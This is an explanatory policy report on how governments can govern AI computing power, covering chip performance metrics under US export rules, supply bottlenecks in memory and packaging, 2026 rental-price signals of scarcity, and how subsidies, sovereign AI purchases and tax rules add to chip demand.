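# Using Computing Power to Steer AI: How Public Policy Shapes the Demand, Supply and Scarcity of AI Chips

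## What AI computing power is, how it is measured and why governments can control it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out arithmetic, and artificial intelligence (AI) uses very large amounts of it. A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer turns a question into an answer by multiplying the incoming data by those weights and adding up the results, many billions of times over. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series, are processors that do many of these multiplications at once.

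The companies that build the most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips, which are physical goods that governments can control. A government can withhold chips from a rival country, ration them, tax them, subsidise them for chosen users or attach conditions to their use. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and both the United States and the European Union have passed laws to subsidise chip factories.

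Compute matters because adding more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors fall smoothly as its developer adds compute, data and weights, although its ability at a particular task can still jump or stall. Developers responded by buying more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since the computing a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. The rest came from spending more on chips.

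### Training and inference

Training creates a model. The chips process a huge collection of text or other data, predict what comes next, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly. They repeat these steps for weeks or months. Thousands of chips must share one job and constantly exchange results, so training needs fast links between chips as well as fast chips.

Inference means running the finished model for users. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies day and night, so inference ends up using more computing power in total than training. Google reported that inference used 60% of its machine learning energy from 2019 to 2021, while Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business estimated inference's share at 80 to 90% for their own workloads.

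Training speed depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while inference speed depends mostly on how fast it reads memory. This is because the chip must fetch the model's weights again for each piece of text it produces, and its arithmetic units sit idle while it does. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, Nvidia's H20 offers competitive value for some inference work, even though the company slowed it down to meet US export limits and it does arithmetic far more slowly than the H100. A rule that limits only arithmetic speed therefore hampers training more than inference.

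### From chip design to cloud rental

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has no factories of its own. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the most advanced chips, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, builds.

The memory comes from other companies, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The H100 has five stacks. Its successor, the H200, has the same processor but six stacks of a newer type, which make it better at inference. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a finished chip; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. A shortage at any one of these steps limits how many finished chips can be made.

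Server makers then mount the chips, often eight to a machine, and data-centre operators link the machines into clusters. Most AI developers rent chips rather than buy them. Outside China, three companies dominate the rental market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers pay by the chip-hour and send their work over the network, so they may be in a different country from the chips they use. This makes remote use hard to control with export laws that apply to shipments of goods.

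### Measuring a chip

The basic unit of computing power is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. People use the term for both a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, and the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits (binary digits) it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A regulator who wants a single figure for every chip therefore has to adjust for the number of bits.

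US export law does this with total processing performance (TPP). The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Formally,

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

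MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" steps (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers' data sheets already include that doubling, so one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. For the H100, the 16-bit speed gives 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and the 8-bit speed gives the same result (1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800). Where different bit lengths give different results, the highest result counts. Speeds that depend on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, do not count.

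The table applies the formula to four Nvidia chips, using the 8-bit speeds that IFP reports. The last column converts TPP into numbers of chips.

| Chip | Trillion dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to match 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (slowed for export) | 296 | about 2,400 | about 134,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 20,000 |
| H200 (2024, more memory) | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 20,000 |
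| B200 (next generation, Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 8,800 |

A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to put a data-centre chip in the strictest category of US control. BIS also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, to cover small chips that are powerful for their size.

TPP is an imperfect measure of usefulness, partly because it treats an operation on 4-bit numbers as worth exactly half an operation on 8-bit numbers, whether or not developers can use 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300, for example, matches the B200 at 8 bits but reaches about 13,500 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which raises its TPP to 54,000. A developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic gains nothing from the extra 4-bit speed, and in December 2025 IFP knew of no leading company that used it to train large models.

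The other weakness of TPP is that it leaves out memory, on which inference depends. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a second test for this or a similar reason. Chips bound for China can receive case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, only if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, whose memory moves 4,800 gigabytes per second, is under both limits, while the B200, at about 8,000, is over both.

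### Measuring a training run

To get from chips to training compute takes one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time in seconds.

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, given that it spends some time waiting for data and for other chips. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 20,000 of them at 30% utilisation deliver 5.94 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second. In 90 days they complete about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over twice the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They would need about 195 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold at which some laws impose duties on developers.

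The estimate depends a lot on the assumptions. At 40% utilisation, the 195 days fall to 146. Using 8-bit arithmetic instead, which doubles the speed without changing the TPP, cuts them to about 97. An outsider who knows how many chips are in a building can therefore estimate only roughly what its owner could train.

The same formula can be used to estimate costs. Sastry and colleagues write that a foreign customer would have had to pay a cloud provider at least $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. But their inputs, including a price of $5.60 per chip-hour, yield about $100 million for a run of GPT-4's size and about $520 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. Rental prices have since fallen. At roughly $2.80 per chip-hour, the rate IFP used for the H200 in late 2025, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $260 million. An individual or a university laboratory could not afford such a run at either price.

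### Four properties that make compute governable

Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI, alongside data and algorithms (the methods and program code that turn data into a model). Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute far more easily than the other two because it is detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to it) and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate compute "high" on all four counts, and data and algorithms "low" or "medium" on each. These ratings are judgements based on concrete reasons rather than formal measurement.

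*Detectability.* Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide. Eight H100s in one of Nvidia's own servers draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 20,000-chip cluster above needs more than 25 megawatts even before networking, storage and cooling. Its owner needs building permits, a large grid connection and cooling plant that satellites can photograph. A dataset or an algorithm, by contrast, is a file that looks like any other. But observation from outside has limits. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, a determined state could build underground, and satellite photographs can't show whether chips are training a model, serving customers or doing something other than AI.

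Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same computing time on a chip. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

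A finished model is a file that its developer may publish or a thief may steal, and after that, controlling the chips that trained it helps little. Meta did considerable safety work on its Llama 2 Chat model before releasing the weights, and researchers undid that work with one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI cannot be enough for the most serious risks, and that governments need some control over development, the stage that uses big clusters. The argument is persuasive for models that only a big cluster can produce, but controlling big clusters does not help with dangerous models that need little compute.

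Compute is *quantifiable*. Officials can multiply the number of chips by the speed listed on their data sheet, and cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. The number of words in a dataset is a poor guide to its value, and the skill of researchers is even harder to quantify. But compute measures what went into a model, and officials mostly want to know what the model can do. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, outperformed people at its task with less than 10²³ FLOP, under a hundredth of GPT-4's total.

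The AI chip supply chain is concentrated in a few firms. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines. TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in the early 2020s. A government can therefore reach nearly every chip by placing duties on these firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security does this by presuming that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip whenever its manufacturer or packaging firm exports it. The exporter can rebut the presumption in a few ways, for instance with an attestation from an approved designer. Such a rule could not work for data, because anyone can collect it.

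Concentration also means that only the few countries that are home to these firms, or can put pressure on those that are, have much say over who receives chips. The shares above describe the market at one moment and may change, because a country that loses access has a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

AI chips are also such a small part of the chip industry that a well-drafted rule can target them without affecting phones, cars and home computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

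### Three uses of compute policy

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible policies by purpose: seeing who has compute and what they do with it (they call this visibility), changing who gets it (allocation), and using it to make people obey rules (enforcement). Their instruments are these:

- **Seeing who has it:** estimates from public information such as satellite images; compulsory reports of large training runs by developers and cloud providers, backed by know-your-customer checks; an international register of AI chips; and monitoring of workloads by methods that protect users' privacy.
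- **Changing who gets it:** subsidised compute for research of public benefit; redistribution between or within countries, including export controls; measures to speed up or slow down AI as a whole, such as production quotas or a government-run reserve of chips; and a joint international project on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory.
- **Enforcing rules through it:** chips that can connect at full speed only to a limited number of others; chips that stop working without a valid digital licence; training runs that cannot start until several parties approve; and cloud providers that cut off customers who break the rules.

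The purposes overlap. An export ban changes who gets chips, but a government can also use one to punish a breach of its rules, and it can do neither well without knowing where the chips are. Many of the instruments also create risks. Reports on training runs would be valuable to spies, and a government or a hacker could abuse the power to switch off chips remotely.

The list is a catalogue of options, and its nineteen authors disagree about which are desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which has a large stake in the outcome. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this stake "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer work by some of the same authors. When the nineteen authors wrote in 2024, export controls and publicly funded research computers already existed, but the chip-level instruments were mostly ideas. For example, nobody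 had yet made a chip that limits its own connections in the way the proposal requires.

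## Finding out what makes compute scarce, and for whom

An official who chooses a policy before knowing why somebody lacks compute may make the problem worse. Compute is scarce when buyers want more of it at the going price than sellers can supply. A high price alone does not show scarcity in this sense, because most people could not afford a large cluster of chips even if anyone with the money could rent one immediately.

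Buyers go without compute for several reasons. In a physical shortage, factories cannot make enough chips, or builders cannot connect enough of them to power, and only more production will help. A queue forms when sellers keep the price below the level that would balance the market, and make customers wait, cap their use or serve favoured clients first. Other buyers lack money, like a university that could rent chips today with a bigger budget, or permission, like a Chinese company that can afford the chips but may not legally buy them. A grant to the university works well if chips are idle somewhere, but in a physical shortage it only takes chips away from another buyer.

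### The scarcest input sets the output

An AI chip needs a processor (cut from a logic wafer), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, and none of these can replace another. A company with enough processors for 1,000 chips, packaging for 900 and HBM for 700 can finish only 700, and buying more processors won't raise that number until it gets more HBM. The finished chips then need a data center with power and cooling.

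The scarcest input to AI chips has changed over time. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, dates the first shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, when four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC expanded its lines, and memory became the tighter limit during 2025. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

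Packaging is still in short supply, however. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, projected that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

Logic wafers were easier to get. Epoch AI estimates, from company revenues and chip specifications, that in 2025 the four designers consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The high shares alone don't prove a shortage, since hardly anyone else buys HBM or CoWoS, but they do mean that a designer has few buyers outside AI to outbid. An AI company that needs more wafers can outbid a phone maker, while one that needs more HBM can mostly take it only from another AI company. Wafers may also become a tighter limit as Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, move to a newer manufacturing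 process.

The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the current bottleneck, accounted for about $20 billion of that $30 billion increase. A subsidy for wafer factories would do little to increase AI chip output as long as memory limits production.

Suppliers have been slow to respond to demand because they fear being left with idle factories. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (spring 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had tripled their combined capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion a year, while about 50 of the largest hardware makers had raised theirs by only half. TSMC's most advanced factories were already running at full capacity, and a new one takes two to three years to build.

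Whether chips or buildings with power run out first depends on the place. In the spring, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction, even though local opposition and lawsuits had blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects the year before. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, by the market reporter SMM, describes the opposite risk in China, that operators can install chips faster than the power grid can expand.

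### Capacity is growing fast all the same

This shortage has come while sales of AI computing power have been growing very rapidly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. It grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 came to market.

Growth looks faster for some uses. Epoch AI also estimates how many requests the world's chips could serve at once when running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model many times. This capacity, across all chips sold to date, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, while the chips' total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. The Russian site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Most of the difference comes from newer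 chips, which have more and faster memory and better links. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the estimated agent capacity of an H200, though Epoch AI expects Rubin to improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

These are estimates of potential throughput. When Epoch AI checked the method against a real model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted figure. But even if the estimates were far off, few industries ever grow as fast. Compute was scarce in 2026 because demand grew even faster. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the number of tokens (chunks of text) processed each week quadrupled between January and March.

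### Signs of a shortage

Rental prices are the most useful sign of scarcity because they respond within days and reflect what somebody will pay for a working chip. Rents for old chips are especially informative, because a chip normally loses value as better ones appear. If its rent rises instead, buyers probably cannot get enough of the new ones. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that the H100, launched in 2022, rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing another tracker, Ornn, reports that by October rents had risen 160% since January for the H200 and 120% for the B200.

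Contract prices for the B300 and GB300, Nvidia's best widely available chips, then fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall SemiAnalysis had seen for many contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

Rents are hard to compare across sellers because they depend on contract length, the network between the chips and whether the provider may interrupt the service. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, raised its list price for the B300 from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour on 1 October. In November, SpaceX was charging small customers about $15 an hour for chips of the same Blackwell generation. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily price assessments around the start of December to deal with this problem. Until assessments like these cover a longer period, an official should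 follow one tracker over time rather than compare prices across trackers.

Order backlogs and waiting times show shortages that rental prices don't reflect, because much of the supply never reaches the open market. By April 2026 the HBM makers had sold most of that year's output, so a new customer who wanted a large amount had to wait until 2027. Amazon had nearly sold out of its Trainium2 chips, and customers had already reserved much of the Trainium4 capacity due the next year. But a backlog can exaggerate demand, since a nervous buyer may place the same order with several suppliers.

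Usage caps show that the shortage has reached the public. In March 2026 Anthropic began to slow access to its models at busy times, and OpenAI shut its video tool Sora to free up computing power. In April GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stopped taking new subscribers for its programming assistant. SMM's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* reports that in September a leading Chinese AI application made free users wait a week after they reached their limit. Turning away paying customers loses a company revenue, so it is believable evidence of a shortage. Limits on free or flat-rate users are weaker evidence, because these users pay nothing extra for each additional request and a company might cap them even with chips to spare.

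Cloud providers also say they cannot meet demand. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned in November 2025 that limits on compute were already holding back growth, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Such statements deserve less weight than prices, because a company asking investors to fund data centres has an incentive to overstate demand.

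### Who gets served first

Large buyers get chips first. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They can pay years ahead, and they decide how much of that compute to keep for their own products.

Even so, money does not always secure compute. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes how Anthropic's chief executive asked Meta for chips and Meta, after some debate, declined for the time being. Anthropic then leased more than 300 megawatts of capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceX, although Musk had often criticised Anthropic. Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer but later cut his team's compute in favour of another project, and Shazeer left for OpenAI.

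For start-ups, contract terms can be a bigger obstacle than the hourly price. Cloud providers used to rent out clusters for short periods. As the biggest AI companies took up the supply, providers began to demand multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% paid upfront, and sometimes a guarantor. One start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 chips for two months and could not find a suitable contract. At $3 per chip-hour, that job would cost about $520,000. A three-year contract for the same chips would cost about $9.5 million, and a 30% deposit alone would come to $2.8 million.

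Y Combinator responded by setting up a cluster for its own start-ups, and other investors reserve chips or guarantee contracts. Start-ups without such backers turn to less reliable providers. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that chip rents in India rose by 20 to 70% in a year, which has pushed growing AI companies into three-year contracts.

Universities have a similar difficulty, because research often needs many chips for a few weeks and a grant rarely covers a long lease. Some run their own machines and charge less than the market price. SMM found a university in north-western China that charged 1.2 yuan an hour for an Nvidia 4090, a gaming chip that researchers also use for AI, while a commercial platform charged 1.92. SMM warns against comparing the two prices directly, since the university has different costs and receives subsidies. We also can't tell from a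 low internal price how long researchers wait for a turn.

A public body could help these users by renting chips on long contracts and subletting them by the week. This would solve a problem with contracts without increasing the world's supply of chips, so someone else would have to go without those chips.

### What a subsidy does when supply is fixed

Economists use elasticities to measure how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, a 10% rise in price cuts the amount buyers want by 5%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%.

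Suppose that a market trades 100 million chip-hours a month at $3 each, and that buyers then want 10% more at any given price. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, a price rise of *p* per cent leaves demand 10 − 0.5*p* per cent above its old level. Supply grows by *s* × *p* per cent, where *s* is the supply elasticity. The market balances when the two are equal:

*p* = 10 ÷ (0.5 + *s*).

If every factory is full, *s* is zero. Suppose *s* rises to 2 after two years, once new factories have opened. These elasticities are illustrative, as nobody has measured them well for AI chips.

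A subsidy can cause this rise in demand. If the government pays every buyer $0.60 an hour, it cuts the price they face by 20%, and with an elasticity of 0.5 they want 10% more compute. The table shows the effects.

| | Supply fixed (*s* = 0) | Supply after two years (*s* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Market price per chip-hour | $3.60 (up 20%) | $3.12 (up 4%) |
| Chip-hours sold per month | 100 million | 108 million |
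| What buyers pay after the subsidy | $3.00 | $2.52 |
| Part of the $0.60 that goes to chip owners | $0.60 | $0.12 |

While the supply of compute is fixed, a subsidy that costs the government $60 million a month goes entirely to chip owners, and nobody gets more computing. After two years, the same subsidy increases the amount of compute bought by 8%, and buyers receive four-fifths of the benefit.

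The result is different when only some users get the subsidy. If they make up a tenth of the market, total demand rises by 1% and the market price by 2%, to $3.06. The subsidised users then pay $2.46 and use 9% more, while everyone else pays the higher price and uses 1% less. A government might want this outcome, but the subsidy is moving compute from some users to others, which will look like growth to anyone who counts only the subsidised users.

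How much the price rises depends on the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity were 1 instead of 0.5, the first price rise would be 10% instead of 20%. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) offers a little evidence from Ramp, a company that issues payment cards to businesses. It reports that Ramp customers' spending on AI tokens grew only 1.5% across August and September 2026, although they used more tokens. Flat spending while prices fall implies an elasticity of about 1 if nothing else changed. But demand for AI was probably growing for other reasons too, which would make the true elasticity lower, and tokens are not the same as chip-hours. With supply fixed, a subsidy to all buyers goes entirely to chip owners at either elasticity.

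While supply is "fixed" in the short run, capacity still grows on a schedule that manufacturers set when they ordered machines and began building. A subsidy announced today can do little to speed that up. But owners can keep older chips running longer when rents are high, so the real short-run elasticity of supply is probably a little above zero.

### Telling policy-made scarcity from market scarcity

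Market scarcity tends to raise prices everywhere, because traders move goods to wherever they sell for most. When a government forbids that trade, prices on the two sides of the border diverge. An official can therefore compare the price of the same chip in both places.

The newest chips cost far more in China than in the United States. A server with eight B300s sold for about $3 million in China at the start of December 2026, against $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to resellers and listings cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). The Chinese price had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 22 million. A worldwide shortage cannot explain why Chinese buyers pay two and a half to four times as much as American buyers for the same machine.

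The premium is only a rough measure of the American ban's effect, because it includes the smugglers' costs and their reward for risk. China's government also steers its large companies away from Nvidia, which probably lowers demand for smuggled servers and so the premium.

Rents for older chips look different. In September the highest monthly rate for an H100 server in the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai, came to 14.76 yuan (about $2) per chip-hour, less than the Silicon Data figure of nearly $3 in August. The contracts differ, and SMM's quotes come from a small market. Still, the prices suggest that the ban had made the best new chips scarce in China without making every chip more expensive than elsewhere. A researcher in Shanghai who could manage with H100s may have been held back more by a lack of money than by the ban.

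Policy can also cause scarcity on both sides of a border, as local limits on building data centres do, and comparing prices won't reveal it. A better test is to ask what would happen if the rule were removed. If developers have chips, power and finance ready and are waiting only for a permit, the permit is what limits computing power. If the chips are on back order until 2027, getting the permit sooner won't add any computing power until they arrive.

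### How much of the demand was speculative

Some companies contract for more compute than they need because they fear running short later. Others have rented compute expecting a boom in demand for their own products that never came. This demand brings sellers real orders, but it can disappear quickly, and a factory built to meet it may open just as buyers are cutting back.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested whether most buyers were speculating. If they were, we would expect rents to drop as soon as money became harder to raise. AI shares fell sharply in October. Nvidia lost 7.6% in the first part of the month, and CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the small cloud companies known as neoclouds, were among the hardest hit. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about these companies' debts. Yet rents were still far above their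 January level. This is consistent with the argument Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia made in April that people who speak of an AI bubble confuse the stock market with the use of chips.

The evidence from November fits it less well. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which draws on reporting by The Information, says one executive saw rents on multi-year contracts for some advanced chips fall by 30 to 40% within weeks. It also says that at a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of those attending wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some AI start-ups had overcommitted, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic reportedly chose not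 to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of falling demand, since the company has also committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's computing capacity through 2029.

Part of the demand was speculative, but probably not most of it. Ornn's hourly price for the B200 fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, after rising 120% between January and October. Unless it had already dropped sharply in between, it was still about twice what it had been at the start of the year. A new American rule on 16 November also caused some of the November fall, by leading operators in South-East Asia to offer their chips to other customers. UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports that the main price indexes were fairly steady by early December. These indexes draw mostly on neoclouds, however, and reflect little of the giants' private contracts.

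Tighter credit makes these signals harder to read. Neoclouds borrow to buy chips and then rent them out. If lenders pull back, neoclouds order fewer chips, which relieves pressure on the factories and can look like the end of a shortage. But a year later they have fewer chips to rent out, which pushes rents up and can cause a new shortage. Large companies may be less exposed. Musk, for example, said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy chips and expand its data centres.

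Musk reported in December 2026 that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large blocks with fast networks. He both rents chips out and wants to rent more, so he is not a neutral source, but his claim fits SpaceX's price cuts for small customers. If he is right, a government renting a few hundred chips for its universities that month could have bargained for a discount, while one seeking a national cluster to train large models would still have been bidding for scarce chips.

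## Estimating how much demand public policy adds

A government that wants a national cluster has to compete for chips with every other buyer. Governments also raise demand without buying anything, for instance by cutting the tax on equipment or requiring companies to store data within the country. The size of this extra demand matters because chip supply responds slowly. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August 2026 that the company could not make enough chips to meet its orders, according to Reuters' *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth in 2027*. When supply is this short, extra public demand mostly raises prices or lengthens the wait for chips.

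### Governments as buyers

"Sovereign AI" usually means a national effort to build AI capacity under domestic control. A government or a favoured local firm buys its own chips instead of renting from a foreign cloud company. This adds to world demand only if the cloud company does not cut its own orders by the same amount.

Aleria, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that sells computing to government bodies and large national enterprises, announced in March 2026 that it would install 8,640 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with plans to expand to 16,000 (Aleria, 2026). It also ordered 28 racks of the newer Rubin chips, which comes to 2,016 chips at 72 per rack. Aleria belongs to International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate whose chairman is also the emirate's deputy ruler (The National, *What the UAE's mega-deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty*, 2026). Aleria's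 purchase therefore appears in no government budget, although it is part of Abu Dhabi's wider AI strategy.

Defence ministries and civil departments also buy AI as a service, and the supplier needs chips to provide it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At $3 per chip-hour, the combined maximum of $800 million would rent about 30,000 chips for a year. That is an upper limit, because the contracts also pay for staff and software, and the suppliers may serve the department partly from chips they already own. Public clusters that provide computing time to researchers add to demand more directly.

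Rules that keep data in the country raise demand by preventing users in different countries from sharing machines. Suppose two countries each need 1,000 chips at their busiest hour and 400 when the other is busiest. A shared data centre can serve both with 1,400 chips, while separate ones need 2,000. A rule that covers only storage has a much smaller effect, since companies can comply by buying disks and still process the data abroad.

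Aleria cites data-location rules as a reason banks, hospitals and public bodies need local machines. But its 8,640 Blackwell chips are in the United States, so only the 2,016 Rubin chips can satisfy a rule that requires processing inside the UAE. Data-location rules therefore explain at most a fifth of the order.

### Tax write-offs

A business normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profit over several years. Full expensing lets it deduct the whole cost in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but the business gets the tax savings sooner.

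A company that buys a $1 million server and pays corporate tax at 21% would ordinarily deduct the cost over six tax years, under the standard US schedule for computers. With future savings discounted at 8% a year, those deductions are worth about $184,000 today. Full expensing, which lets the company deduct the whole cost in the first year, is worth $210,000. It therefore cuts the server's after-tax cost from $816,000 to $790,000, or by 3.2%. With the demand elasticity of 0.5 from the previous section, the company would want about 1.6% more equipment. A start-up with no taxable profit gains nothing at first, because it has nothing to deduct the cost from.

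The United States restored full expensing for equipment in 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) sets out. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) estimates that this change, together with more generous rules on research costs and interest, raises investment across the economy by 1.5%. That figure covers much more than chips, but it suggests that the effect is modest.

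The budget figures look larger. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed denying full expensing to AI data centres unless they meet a high environmental standard. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson) estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036. Its low and high cases are about $17 billion and $47 billion, and differ mainly in how many data centres the bill would cover.

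Most of the $29.9 billion is tax that companies would pay later anyway, and in the central estimate the bill loses revenue from 2034 onwards. Dividing the total by the price of a chip therefore doesn't give the extra demand. Lautz and colleagues, who oppose the bill, also warn that it could push data centres abroad. To the extent that happened, American demand for chips would fall and world demand would barely change. Local tax breaks for data centres raise the same difficulty, since they may only move a building from one state to another.

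### Export promotion

The US government also helps American companies sell whole AI systems abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose packages for foreign buyers. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that each package had to cover hardware, data, models, security and applications. US commercial diplomats present the packages to foreign governments, and the chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

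These kinds of help affect demand differently. Cheaper finance can let a buyer make a purchase it could not otherwise afford, while a faster licence mostly brings forward a sale that was already likely. If American diplomats persuade a ministry to choose Nvidia over Huawei, demand for Nvidia's chips rises but total world demand for AI chips stays the same.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications and in November 2026 named 33 groups, led by 19 companies. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that being chosen brings access to government support but no export contract. The selection therefore added no committed purchases by itself. Demand from a second route, which opened to applications on 30 November, may be easier to measure because companies apply with a specific deal and need to supply only the parts it requires.

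### Buying before a restriction arrives

Restrictions can also raise demand if buyers expect them. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips a quarter and expects a ban in six months. It might order 30,000 in each of the next two quarters, enough to cover its needs for a year and a half. Its orders would triple and then stop, but over that year and a half it would buy no more than it would have without the ban, unless it also built up a reserve that it never used.

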